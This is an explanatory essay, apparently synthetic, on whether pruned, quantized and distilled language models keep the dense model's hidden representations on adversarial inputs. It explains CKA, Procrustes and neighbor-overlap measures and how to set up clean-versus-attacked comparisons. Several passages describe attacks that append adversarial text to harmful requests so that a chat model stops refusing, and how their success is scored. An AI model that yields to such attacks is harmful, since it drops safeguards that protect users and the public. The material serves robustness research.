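# Do compressed language models keep the dense model's internal representations under adversarial attack?

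## What is being compared, and why might compression change it?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text using billions of learned numbers called weights. Running the network with every weight at full precision takes a lot of memory and computing time, so developers often compress a model before using it. They delete some weights (pruning), store the weights less precisely (quantization), or train a smaller network to imitate the original (distillation). The original network is called the dense model, and the result is called the compressed model. *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compared seven compression methods. Storing most weights in 4 bits each shrank one of Meta's LLaMA models, which has 8 billion weights, from 15 gigabytes to 5.4, and the compressed model kept more than 99% of the original's score on tests of factual knowledge.

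A separate question is whether the compressed model still computes its answers in the same way as the dense model. This question is more pressing for adversarial inputs, which somebody has altered on purpose to make the model err or drop a safeguard. On these inputs, do the compressed model's hidden states (the vectors of numbers its layers produce between input and output) still resemble the dense model's?

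### Why equal accuracy does not settle it

Accuracy is an average, and two models can reach the same average by getting different questions right. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) quantized the chat version of Llama-2-7B to 4 bits and tested both models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. The dense model scored 47.21% and the quantized model scored 0.58 points less, yet 8.26% of the answers switched between right and wrong. About 4.4% of the questions went from right to wrong and 3.8% went the other way, so the changes nearly cancelled out. Larger differences are possible. In *The Illusion of Equivalency*, Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) proved that when two models both score 60%, the questions they both answer correctly may make up as little as 20% of the test or as much as 60%.

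Dutta and colleagues found that compression changed answers most often when the dense model's best and second-best options were close in probability. Adversarial inputs may be especially prone to such changes, because an attack that stops as soon as the label changes leaves the model barely favoring the new label, and a slight change to the weights can then tip the answer either way. This is an inference from how attacks work, and it concerns outputs rather than internal representations, since a nearly undecided model can change its answer after a very small internal shift.

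A model's outputs and its internal representations need separate measurements, because many different hidden states can lead to the same output. A sentiment classifier, for example, reduces a vector of hundreds of numbers to "positive" or "negative". *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) separates three effects of compression that benchmark accuracy combines: how far the predicted probabilities move, how many word choices change as a result, and how those changes alter the model's answers. All three concern outputs, which the model computes from its hidden states.

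Accuracy on ordinary inputs is also a poor guide to behavior under attack. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) gave an early demonstration in *Beyond Preserved Accuracy*. They compressed BERT, a text model from 2018, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Two of the compressed copies scored about 81% on unaltered text. Under a word-substitution attack, accuracy fell to 4.4% for one and 40.2% for the other, compared with 8.1% for the dense model. The copy that scored 40.2% had been quantized to 8 bits without further training. After a little more training it scored 7.1% under attack, so the higher score does not show a general benefit of quantization. For current models, von Rad and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.04 between retained performance and retained safety across 17 pairings of method and model. These pairings cover two model families and are too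 few to rule out a moderate link, but they do not support inferring safety from benchmark scores.

### How a text becomes hidden states

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each token in a table. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, write this as

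h⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾), for l = 1, …, L,

where h⁽⁰⁾ is the starting vector, f⁽ˡ⁾ is the computation in layer l, and h⁽ˡ⁾ is the hidden state after that layer. Each layer does two things. Its attention part gathers information from other tokens, in most chat models only from earlier ones, and adds the result to the token's vector. Its second part, a small network known as the MLP, processes each token's vector on its own and again adds the result. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this running sum the residual stream.

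After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state by one more matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. A classifier's final step is smaller and produces one score per label.

LLaMA-2-7B has 32 layers, each of which produces a hidden state of 4,096 numbers for every token, according to *Compression Trinity* (2026). A 20-token prompt therefore produces 640 hidden states. Researchers who want one vector per text usually take the last token's hidden state or average over all tokens.

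Every layer works on the running sum, so altering a weight in layer 3 changes the hidden state there and the inputs to layers 4 to 32. Those layers may amplify or dampen the change.

### Pruning

The oldest way to choose which weights to delete is by magnitude: set the weights closest to zero to exactly zero. This works badly in large language models, and Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, explain why. A few positions in the hidden state carry values about 100 times larger than the rest, so a small weight attached to one of them can matter more than a large weight elsewhere. Their method, Wanda, multiplies the two sizes:

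S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖₂

Here W_ij is the weight from input j to output i, and ‖X_j‖₂ is the norm of input j, a measure of its size across a sample of text. Suppose a unit has two weights, 0.2 and 0.5, and the inputs they multiply are typically 10 and 1. The unit's output is 0.2 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5. Magnitude pruning deletes the 0.2 weight, which leaves an output of 0.5. Wanda scores the weights 2.0 and 0.5, so it deletes the 0.5 weight, which leaves an output of 2.0. Wanda ranks the weights separately for each output, so every unit loses the same share of its weights. With half its weights set to zero, LLaMA-2-70B averaged 67.03% over seven tasks under Wanda and 60.93% under magnitude pruning, compared with 67.08% for the dense model. Under Wanda, the 7B model lost more, falling from 59.71% to 56.24%.

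SparseGPT, the main alternative to Wanda, also adjusts the weights that remain. *ACE-Compression* (2026) describes SparseGPT's objective as finding a sparse matrix W̃ that minimizes ‖WX − W̃X‖², the squared difference between the layer's old and new outputs, measured only on the sample text X.

That restriction matters for adversarial inputs because the sample, or calibration text, is ordinary prose. Sun and colleagues used 128 passages from a large collection of web pages. When von Rad and colleagues calibrated on reasoning problems instead of web text, a pruned LLaMA-3.1-8B solved 55% of a set of school mathematics problems, up from 36.9%. Pruning evidently preserves the abilities that the calibration text uses, and few web pages contain text written to mislead a model. Neither method specifically protects weights that matter only on such text. A wider gap under attack is therefore plausible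 for pruned models, though this doesn't show that one exists. The argument is weaker for quantization, where von Rad and colleagues found no significant gain from the same change of calibration text.

Wanda and SparseGPT can set weights to zero anywhere, or follow a 2:4 pattern, which keeps two weights in every group of four and suits some graphics processors. Structured pruning is coarser. *COMPACT* (2025) describes it as removing whole rows and columns of the weight matrices (width pruning) or whole layers (depth pruning). Removing layers can do damage that does not show up at all on a multiple-choice test. When He and colleagues removed the attention part of eight layers in the open model Mistral-7B, its multiple-choice average went from 69.3 to 69.8, but its average on tasks that require writing out an answer fell from 22.3 to 13.2.

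### Quantization

Developers usually publish a model with 16 bits per weight, and that version serves as the dense model in most comparisons. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values. The simplest method, round-to-nearest, places 16 evenly spaced levels from the smallest weight in a group to the largest and moves each weight to the closest level. In the notation of *TTQ* (2026), a weight W with zero point Z and scale S is stored as the code (W − Z)/S, rounded to a whole number from 0 to 15. The model later restores the weight as code × S + Z.

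Take a group of five weights between −0.30 and 0.45. The range is 0.75, so S = 0.75/15 = 0.05 and Z = −0.30.

| Original weight | (W − Z)/S | Stored code | Restored weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0.0 | 0 | −0.30 |
| −0.07 | 4.6 | 5 | −0.05 |
| 0.02 | 6.4 | 6 | 0.00 |
| 0.11 | 8.2 | 8 | 0.10 |
| 0.45 | 15.0 | 15 | 0.45 |

Rounding changes each weight by at most half a step, or 0.025. If the largest weight were 1.20 instead of 0.45, the step would double to 0.10, and the largest possible error for every other weight would double to 0.05. This is why each group of weights, often 128 of them, has its own scale.

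More refined methods reduce the most harmful errors. *AWQ* (2023) found that protecting 1% of the weights greatly reduces the quantization error, and that those weights are better identified by the size of their inputs than by their own size. Its method therefore scales up the important weights before rounding. GPTQ, the method in the MMLU example above, compensates for rounding errors differently. Some schemes also round the values that flow between layers, often to 8 bits, so quantization affects the hidden states directly as well as through the weights.

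### Distillation

In distillation, developers train a smaller model (the student) to reproduce the output probabilities of the dense model (the teacher). Some methods also train the student to match the teacher's intermediate vectors. Without this extra training, the student's internal representations can differ from the teacher's even when their outputs match.

Distilling a large model from scratch takes a lot of compute, so developers now tend to prune first and distill afterwards. Nvidia's Minitron models include two half-size versions of LLaMA-3.1-8B made this way, one with half the layers removed and one with narrower layers. Von Rad and colleagues estimate that the training took 120 to 140 hours on a large cluster, while pruning the same model with Wanda took 41 seconds.

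### Which comparisons each method allows

The shape of the copy decides what a researcher can compare.

| Method | Number of layers | Width of the hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | Same | Same |
| Pruning of single weights, including 2:4 | Same | Same |
| Width pruning | Same | Same if only matrices inside the layers shrink, otherwise smaller |
| Depth pruning | Smaller | Same |
| Distillation | Set by the student, often half | Set by the student |

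Where both columns read "same", a researcher can compare the vectors at, say, layer 10 of each model number by number. Width pruning sometimes permits this too. For example, *Compression Trinity* halved the inner dimension of LLaMA-2-7B's MLPs from 11,008 to 5,504, which leaves the hidden state at 4,096. If layers have been removed, the researcher must first decide which layers correspond. Vectors of different widths can't be subtracted, so comparing them requires a score such as CKA, which depends only on how each model arranges the same inputs relative to one another.

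Hidden states of the same shape may still not be directly comparable. A copy pruned or quantized without further training keeps the dense model's coordinates, so the 200th number in a hidden state plays the same role in both models. One of the quantized copies that Xu and colleagues tested had BERT's full 12 layers, but they had trained it separately, starting from the general-purpose BERT rather than the finished classifier. Its hidden states would differ from the classifier's partly because of that separate training.

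### Two kinds of adversarial input

Research on adversarial inputs began with images. *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner, 2023) describes how changes to an image too small for a person to notice could produce confident wrong answers. In text, by contrast, a reader can see when one word has replaced another.

Word-substitution attacks on text classifiers try to preserve the text's meaning so that the correct label stays the same. The attacker swaps some words for near-synonyms ("dull" for "dreary" in a film review) and checks whether the classifier's label changes. If the substitutions preserve the meaning, any change is an error. Xu and colleagues used an attack that queries the model repeatedly but needs no access to its weights.

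Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker words or extends a prompt so that the model complies anyway. Chhabra and Khalili studied the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average hidden states on harmful and on harmless requests. They tested plain harmful requests, the same requests with adversarial text attached, and changes to how the model samples its words. Only the requests with attached text are adversarial inputs in the sense used here, because changing the sampling settings can change the reply but not the hidden states of the prompt.

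### Measuring robustness

Three numbers describe how well a classifier performs. Suppose a dense model labels 90 of 100 test texts correctly, and an attacker then tries to make the model mislabel those 90 texts and succeeds with 54.

- Clean accuracy, the share of unaltered texts it labels correctly, is 90%.
- Accuracy under attack, the share still correct after the attacker has altered them, is 36%.
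- Attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that work, is 54 out of 90, or 60%.

Now suppose a compressed copy labels 80 of the 100 texts correctly and the attacker overturns 48 of them. The attack success rate is still 60%, so the copy is no less robust by that measure. Its accuracy under attack drops to 32% because it was less accurate before the attack. When the attacker targets only correctly labeled texts, accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate), so a fair comparison needs at least two of the three numbers.

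For chat models, the only measure is usually the attack success rate, which depends on what counts as success. Chhabra and Khalili sent 100 harmful prompts and counted an attack as successful if the reply lacked a typical refusal phrase such as "I cannot". That rule can mislead when the compressed copy is badly damaged. When He and colleagues removed the attention part from eight layers of Alibaba's open model Qwen-2.5-7B, it answered a simple arithmetic question with strings of random characters. The same gibberish in reply to a harmful request would count as a successful attack because it contains no refusal. Von Rad and colleagues instead relied partly on a trained classifier of harmful replies, which agreed with human annotators in 91% of the cases they checked.

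## How is the similarity of two models' hidden layers measured?

If two units in one layer of a network are swapped, along with the weights that connect them to the next layer, the network's outputs stay the same. The values in its hidden states are now in a different order, though, so comparing them one by one with the original's would show a large difference even though the two networks are equivalent. Networks trained from different random initial weights routinely differ in this way.

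Mixing a layer's units, like reordering them, can leave the network's output unchanged. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) shows that if the next layer multiplies the states X by weights W, then replacing X with XA and W with A⁻¹W leaves the product unchanged for any invertible matrix A. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method that looks for correlated combinations of units in the two networks, gives the same score for X and XA. But the paper proves that any score with this property gives the same result for all representations at least as wide as the number of inputs. A hidden state in LLaMA-2-7B has 4,096 numbers, so a CCA comparison on 1,000 texts would generally be uninformative. The paper argues that a score should instead stay the same if all the states rotate or reflect together, or grow by one common factor, but not if some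 directions stretch relative to others.

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) proved that if two networks match up to a linear map at two adjacent layers, and the task uses every unit, then their units match one to one, apart from order and scale. Language models probably don't meet the second condition, since many keep most of their accuracy after heavy pruning.

For every measure below, a researcher runs the same n inputs through both models and takes one hidden state per input at a chosen layer. The dense model's states form the rows of a matrix X, and the compressed model's states form the rows of a matrix Y. Row i of each matrix comes from the same input. Centering a matrix means subtracting each column's average from the entries in that column, so that every column averages zero.

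### Cosine and Euclidean distance

The direct approach compares the two vectors for each input. If x is the dense state and y the compressed state, then

distance = ‖x − y‖ and cosine = x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖).

Dividing the distance by ‖x‖ gives the relative change. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, regardless of their lengths. Both measures require hidden states of equal width with the same axes.

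A large offset common to all inputs can make the cosine meaningless. For example, the states (3, 1, 100) and (−3, −1, 100) are opposites in their first two coordinates, but their cosine is 0.998. This problem could realistically occur in language models, because Sun and colleagues found that a few positions carry values about 100 times larger than the rest. Centering removes the offset. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) uses the centered cosine to compare the hidden states of models trained on clean and corrupted data.

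Rotating all the states changes both measures. This is a fault when comparing a distilled student with its teacher, because the student's axes have no particular relation to the teacher's. It is useful for a copy pruned or quantized without further training, because the copy's layer 11 still has roughly the dense model's weights, which were trained on inputs along the dense model's axes. If compression rotated the states at layer 10, layer 11 would receive scrambled inputs and the model would fail, but any score that stays the same under rotation would still show a perfect match. Rounding or deleting weights is unlikely to produce a pure rotation, but the direct measures are still the stricter test for such a copy and should be included.

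### Linear CKA

Kornblith and colleagues proposed comparing how each model arranges the inputs relative to one another. For each model, take the inner product of every pair of centered states. This gives two n × n tables, XX′ and YY′, where X′ is X with rows and columns exchanged. Then treat each table as one long list of numbers and compute the cosine between the two lists. The result is linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), and a shorter formula gives the same number:

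CKA = ‖Y′X‖² / (‖X′X‖ ‖Y′Y‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA ranges from 0 to 1 and equals 1 when the tables are proportional. Both tables are n × n regardless of the width of the hidden states, so CKA can compare the dense model with a narrower copy. CKA stays the same if all of a model's hidden states are rotated together, scaled by the same factor, or shifted by the same vector, because rotation preserves inner products, the scale factor cancels in the division, and centering removes the shift.

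Take four inputs whose dense states are (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), and a compressed copy that loses the second coordinate, which leaves (3, 0), (3, 0), (−3, 0) and (−3, 0). The first row of the dense table is 10, 8, −8, −10. The first row of the compressed table is 9, 9, −9, −9. In the shorter formula, X′X has 36 and 4 on its diagonal, Y′Y and Y′X each have 36 and 0, and all other entries are zero. So

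CKA = 36² / (√(36² + 4²) × 36) = 1296 / 1304 = 0.994.

Yet the copy has lost a direction that held a tenth of the variance (4 out of 40), so the first and second inputs now have identical states. If the correct label depended on the second coordinate, a classifier could label every input correctly from the dense states but only half of them from the compressed states.

The first evidence for preferring CKA came from a matching test. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image networks that differed only in their random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they used each measure to find the most similar layer of another, which should be the layer at the same depth. Linear CKA was correct 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and the best CCA variant 15.1%. The differences were much smaller on transformers, where every measure passed the test and a CCA variant was among the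 best. The case for preferring CKA is therefore less clear for language models than its popularity suggests.

### Orthogonal Procrustes

Procrustes analysis rotates one set of states to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what is left over. It looks for the rotation or reflection Q that minimizes ‖XQ − Y‖. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, give the squared distance at the best fit as

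‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖X′Y‖∗,

where ‖·‖∗ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. For the four inputs this is 40 + 36 − 2 × 36 = 4, which is just the four deleted values of 1 or −1, squared and added up. No rotation can make up for the loss.

Researchers often remove the effect of scale by converting the fit into an angle whose cosine is ‖X′Y‖∗ / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖). In the example, the cosine is 36 / (√40 × 6) = 0.949 and the angle is about 18 degrees. CKA is also a cosine, and its value of 0.994 corresponds to an angle of about 6 degrees, so the two measures give different sizes for the loss even on a common scale.

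Procrustes requires states of equal width. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) therefore first projects both models onto the same number of dimensions, and treats that number as a separate analytical choice. The number of dimensions can't exceed the number of centered inputs minus one, so a test with 100 prompts allows at most 99. Another option is to pad the narrower vectors with zeros.

### Nearest-neighbor overlap

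The last measure compares only which inputs lie close together in each model. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) define it in *From Plato to Aristotle* as the fraction of an input's k nearest neighbors that the two models share, averaged over m inputs. If an input's neighbors are {A, B, C} in one model and {A, C, D} in the other, that input scores 2/3.

The overlap works at any width, and with Euclidean distances it doesn't change when all states are rotated, scaled by the same factor or shifted by the same vector. If the researcher first scales every state to unit length, a common shift can change the overlap. Some changes that would lower CKA also leave the overlap the same, such as stretching all large distances while keeping their order. The measure therefore suits distilled copies, where there may be no reason to expect exact distances to match, but is rather lenient for quantized ones.

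The nearest-neighbor overlap is hard to interpret without k, the number of neighbors, and m, the number of inputs. Under random pairing, the expected overlap is k/(m − 1), or about 0.01 for 10 neighbors among 1,000 inputs. Shi and colleagues also show that adding inputs while keeping k fixed brings the neighbors closer, so the overlap compares the models at a finer scale. Overlaps from 500 clean texts and 100 attacked ones would therefore not be comparable at the same k.

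The next table shows the effect of five changes to the four dense states. The cosine and distance columns give averages over the inputs before centering, and the overlap column uses one neighbor.

| Change | Cosine | Distance | CKA | Procrustes angle | Neighbor overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate all states by 90° | 0 | 4.47 | 1 | 0° | 1 |
| Double all states | 1 | 3.16 | 1 | 0° | 1 |
| Add 10 to every first coordinate | 0.04 | 10 | 1 | 0° | 1 |
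| Delete the second coordinate | 0.949 | 1 | 0.994 | 18° | 1 |
| Delete the first coordinate | 0.316 | 3 | 0.110 | 72° | 0 |

Nearest-neighbor overlap shows no change at all when the second coordinate disappears, because the inputs that merge were already each other's nearest neighbors.

### Why CKA depends mostly on high-variance directions

A principal component is a direction in which the states vary, and analysts rank components from the most variance to the least. Kornblith and colleagues rewrote linear CKA in these terms:

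CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σλᵢ² √Σμⱼ²)

The λᵢ are proportional to the variances of the dense model's components, and the μⱼ to those of the compressed model's. The term ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² is the squared overlap between how the dense model's component i and the compressed model's component j spread out the inputs. When the models are similar, their components match up in pairs, and each pair is weighted in proportion to the square of its variance. In the worked example, the variances are in the ratio 36 to 4 (90% and 10% of the total), so the weights are in the ratio 1296 to 16 (98.8% and 1.2%).

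Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, derived how two similarity scores change when noise of equal variance replaces one component of the data. CKA falls by roughly that component's share of the summed squared variances, while the cosine of the Procrustes angle falls by its share of the total variance. They confirmed both predictions on five sets of recordings from monkeys' brains. They also adjusted artificial data until the scores reached chosen values, and found on one of these data sets that a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA, but not the reverse.

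Ding and colleagues measured how much of a language model's representation can be removed before CKA detects the change. They deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, smallest first, and called the loss detectable once the CKA difference from the original layer exceeded the typical difference between two BERTs with different random starts. To measure the effect of the deletions, they trained a simple classifier to predict sentiment from the remaining components. Its accuracy was 80% with no components deleted, compared with 50% for chance.

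| Measure | Components deleted before the loss is detectable | Sentiment accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

The CCA variant looks best here, but it failed a different check. It rated the seventh layers of two BERTs with different random initializations as less similar to each other than one BERT's seventh layer is to any of its other layers.

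A few extreme coordinates make the problem worse. In synthetic data, *Geometric Stability* (2026) removed only the leading component, and linear CKA fell from 1.0 to 0.27. If one coordinate of a language model's hidden state varies 100 times as much as the others, its variance is 10,000 times theirs, and CKA compares almost nothing but that coordinate. To avoid this, *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), which compares a model's states on clean and altered text, removes the five coordinates with the highest variance before computing CKA. Five is arbitrary, so it makes sense to report the score both with and without the removal.

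Small errors barely change CKA. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) proves that if the first model's centered states are X and the second's are X + E, the shortfall 1 − CKA is at most about 2‖E‖² / ‖X′X‖. The bound depends on the square of the error, so doubling the error can quadruple the shortfall. Quantization mostly produces small errors, so its CKA scores are likely to be close to 1. A drop from 0.998 to 0.992 quadruples the shortfall and may mean that the error has doubled, but it would be hard to see on a chart with an axis from 0 to 1.

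### Too few inputs inflate CKA

Every input has a positive inner product with itself in both models, so the diagonals of the two tables agree even if the models have nothing in common. With many dimensions and few inputs, unrelated vectors are nearly at right angles. The entries off the diagonal are then small and the diagonal decides the score. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, quote an approximation for unrelated random data. When both models have width P and there are N inputs, it reduces to

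CKA ≈ P / (P + N + 1).

For hidden states of 4,096 numbers, this predicts the following scores for two models that share nothing:

| Inputs | Expected CKA |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.29 |

These figures are lower for real hidden states, whose variance is concentrated in far fewer directions than that of random data. But plain CKA can clearly still mislead with 100 prompts, the number of harmful requests in Chhabra and Khalili's test of refusal.

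The remedy is a debiased estimator. Write K̃ and L̃ for the two tables with their diagonals set to zero, m for the number of inputs and **1** for a column of ones. The unbiased version of the numerator is

[tr(K̃L̃) + (**1**′K̃**1**)(**1**′L̃**1**) / ((m − 1)(m − 2)) − 2(**1**′K̃L̃**1**) / (m − 2)] / (m(m − 3)),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and the two terms in the denominator change in the same way. The debiased score runs from −1 to 1 and stays near 0 for unrelated data. Murphy and colleagues compared random tables with 1,024 rows and up to 250,000 columns. Plain CKA climbed toward its maximum as columns were added, and debiased CKA stayed at zero. They then compared image networks with brain recordings, once with the images correctly paired and once with the pairing shuffled. Plain CKA hardly distinguished the two cases. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled data and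 slightly positive for the correctly paired brain scans.

The debiased score is still weighted toward high variance, and it is 0.995 on the four-input example. The correction also doesn't apply to Procrustes, which has the same weakness when there are far fewer inputs than dimensions, because some rotation will then fit almost any set of states onto any other. For Procrustes, the practical safeguard is a shuffled control.

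Computing CKA on n inputs requires two n × n tables, which can exceed a computer's memory when n is large. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) avoids this by computing the score's components on small batches, with the tables' diagonals set to zero. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) found that 10,000 varied images gave accurate linear CKA scores for a data set of over a million. The number needed may differ for text.

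Papers often do not say which version of CKA they used. Cloos, Yang and Cueva found 12 distinct versions in five published code packages, and the versions gave widely different scores for the same pair of data sets (*A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, 2024).

### A few moved inputs can collapse the score

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, studied what happens when part of the data shifts. Take centered states X, make an exact copy, leave a subset S of the copy in place and move all the other points a distance c in one direction. As c grows, linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

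(ρ / (1 − ρ)) × (‖mean of S‖² / average of ‖x‖²) × √D,

where ρ is the share of points in S (at most one half) and D is the effective number of dimensions, which equals 1 if all the variance lies in one direction. The same limit applies if S moves and everything else stays. The direction of the shift does not enter the formula, so the shift may be one that the next layer's weights cancel out completely.

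The worst case is a single outlier. Suppose 1,000 inputs share the four dense states of the worked example, with 250 inputs in each state. If a copy matches the original perfectly except for one input, which lies very far away, its CKA with the original is about 0.001. Procrustes is affected just as badly, with an angle that approaches 88 degrees. Nearest-neighbor overlap would hardly change in a real data set, because only the moved input and those that had it as a neighbor are affected.

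Davari and colleagues found the same behavior in a trained image classifier. They moved the states of one class away from the others without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA dropped quickly toward 0, although a single linear classifier could still sort both the original and the moved states with over 90% accuracy. Moving just one point also lowered CKA, but the point had to be moved much further.

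An attack could easily push a few texts far from the rest in the compressed model but not in the dense one. CKA on the attacked inputs would then fall sharply, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the compressed model processes attacked text differently in general. Because a few outliers can cause such a drop, *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* goes too far in describing a low CKA as definitive evidence that the relations among inputs have fundamentally changed. A histogram of distances for individual inputs would distinguish a general change from a few extreme cases.

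### Scores that change while behavior does not

CKA can also change a lot with almost no effect on what a network does. Davari and colleagues took an image classifier with 85.9% accuracy and trained it further to change the CKA between its layers while keeping its outputs. They could raise the similarity of all layers (85.5% accuracy) or lower it (85.4%). They could also make the grid of scores resemble a Christmas tree or a carrot, with accuracy between 85.3% and 85.7%. In one of the altered networks, they found that training had displaced part of a single class, much as the theorem would suggest.

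These comparisons were between layers of one network. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) similarly trained separate language models to have low CKA with one another. The models' outputs and the gradients of their prediction errors remained very similar. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows mathematically that CKA also falls without such training if irrelevant noise is added to one of two otherwise identical representations.

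The manipulation experiments show that CKA can be lowered harmlessly, but they give no estimate of how often ordinary pruning or quantization does this. Nobody compresses a model in order to distort its CKA, and Davari and colleagues say that many applications may never encounter some of the problematic changes.

Compression has unintentionally produced the opposite error, a high score for a copy that no longer works. *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (2026) removed half the layers of language models, which reduced their accuracy on a multiple-choice test to the level of guessing. The remaining layers still had high CKA with the deep layers of the dense model. *The Triangle of Similarity* (2026) found a milder version in image models. With 40% of the weights removed, CKA between the pruned and original networks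 often stayed above 0.8, while accuracy fell much more steeply.

### Which measure tracks behavior best

Ding and colleagues tested this by collecting many versions of a model, choosing the one that performed best, and checking whether the versions least similar to it also differed most in performance. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the score orders the versions perfectly. Their results for BERT models were:

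| What varied | Performance measured | Procrustes | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and random start | Reading sentiment from the states | 0.890 | 0.905 |
| Number of deleted components | Reading sentiment from the states | 0.860 | 0.751 |
| Random seed of the final training | Sentence pairs that defeat a word-overlap shortcut | 0.551 | 0.462 |
| Random seeds of all training | Stress test with antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 |
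| Random seeds of all training | Stress test with numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 |

Procrustes did clearly better when the loss was in the smaller components and when the models differed only in their final training. Neither measure was clearly better in the other tests. The third row is encouraging for the study of robustness, because similarity computed on ordinary sentences still partly predicted accuracy on misleading ones. In the last two rows, where the models differed from the start of training, neither measure was very useful. None of these tests involved an attacker or a compressed model.

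There is no general threshold for a good similarity score. Cloos, Li and colleagues asked how closely artificial data must match a brain recording before a classifier can extract most of the same information from the artificial data. A Procrustes score above 0.5 (where 1 is a perfect match) was enough for one recording, but another required more than 0.8. With CKA, even a score close to 1 was sometimes not enough.

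### Which measures to report together

Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures and specifying which kind of similarity each one captures. Which measures suit a compressed model depends mainly on whether it still has the same hidden-layer axes as the dense model.

| Copy | Direct distance and centered cosine | Debiased CKA and Procrustes | Neighbor overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantized, or pruned weight by weight, without further training | Yes, for each input | Yes | Optional |
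| Layers removed, without further training | Yes, once the layers are matched | Yes | Optional |
| Same width, with substantial further training | Only as a supplement | Yes | Yes |
| Narrower hidden state, or a distilled student | No | Yes, with equalized widths for Procrustes | Yes |

When the measures disagree, the pattern often shows how the representations differ. A high CKA with a large Procrustes angle suggests losses in low-variance directions, as in the worked example. If CKA is low but the representations of most inputs have barely moved, a few outliers are probably responsible. A large direct distance with a small Procrustes angle indicates rotation or rescaling. This is harmless in a distilled student but can be serious in a copy whose later layers never adapted to the change.

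Copies with missing layers need one further precaution, which is to decide which layers to compare before looking at the scores. Matching each remaining layer to its most similar dense layer gives a fairly high score by chance, because the score is the best of many. Correcting for this is not straightforward. When Shi and colleagues corrected the highest CKA over all layer pairs for the LLaMA-1 models, the trend with model size reversed, from 0.68 to −0.85. At a fixed middle or final layer, the trend in language models kept its sign after correction.

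Each score also needs a shuffled control, which pairs the dense model's states with the compressed model's states for different inputs. Researchers should report the number of inputs, the layer, the estimator and, for neighbor overlap, k. They should use the same settings for the clean gap and the adversarial gap, because a smaller set of attacked texts could by itself change the score. Estimated directions, such as the refusal direction, need a separate check, the noise floor, because sampling error alone makes two estimates of the same direction differ.

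## How should a comparison on clean and attacked inputs be set up?

The two models already differ on ordinary text, and an attack may move either of them, so a comparison needs four measurements. Take a text x and an adversarial version of it, x′, and record the hidden state at one layer of each model. (From here on, x stands for the text, not for its hidden state.)

| | Clean input x | Adversarial input x′ |
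|---|---|---|
| Dense model | h(x) | h(x′) |
| Compressed model | g(x) | g(x′) |

The distance between the two states in the left column is the clean gap, and the distance in the right column is the adversarial gap. The difference between the two states in a row is the shift the attack causes in that model. The adversarial gap alone can't show an effect of the attack, since a heavily pruned copy may be just as far from the dense model on any text.

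### When does an attack change the difference?

Suppose the two models' hidden states have the same width and the same axes. Write d(x) = g(x) − h(x) for the difference between the models, s_D = h(x′) − h(x) for the dense model's shift and s_C = g(x′) − g(x) for the compressed model's shift. Then

d(x′) = g(x′) − h(x′) = [g(x) + s_C] − [h(x) + s_D] = d(x) + (s_C − s_D).

The difference between the dense and compressed models' representations on the adversarial input equals their difference on the clean input plus the difference between the shifts the attack causes in each. An attack can therefore shift both representations a long way without changing the difference between them, as long as it shifts both in the same way.

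As an example, let h(x) = (4, 2) and g(x) = (4, 1), so the clean difference is (0, −1) and the clean gap is 1. The attack shifts the dense state by (−3, 1), to (1, 3). The adversarial gap then depends on the compressed model's shift:

| Compressed model's shift | Its state on x′ | Difference on x′ | Adversarial gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−3, 1) | (1, 2) | (0, −1) | 1 |
| (−3, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, −3) | 3 |
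| (−3, 2) | (1, 3) | (0, 0) | 0 |
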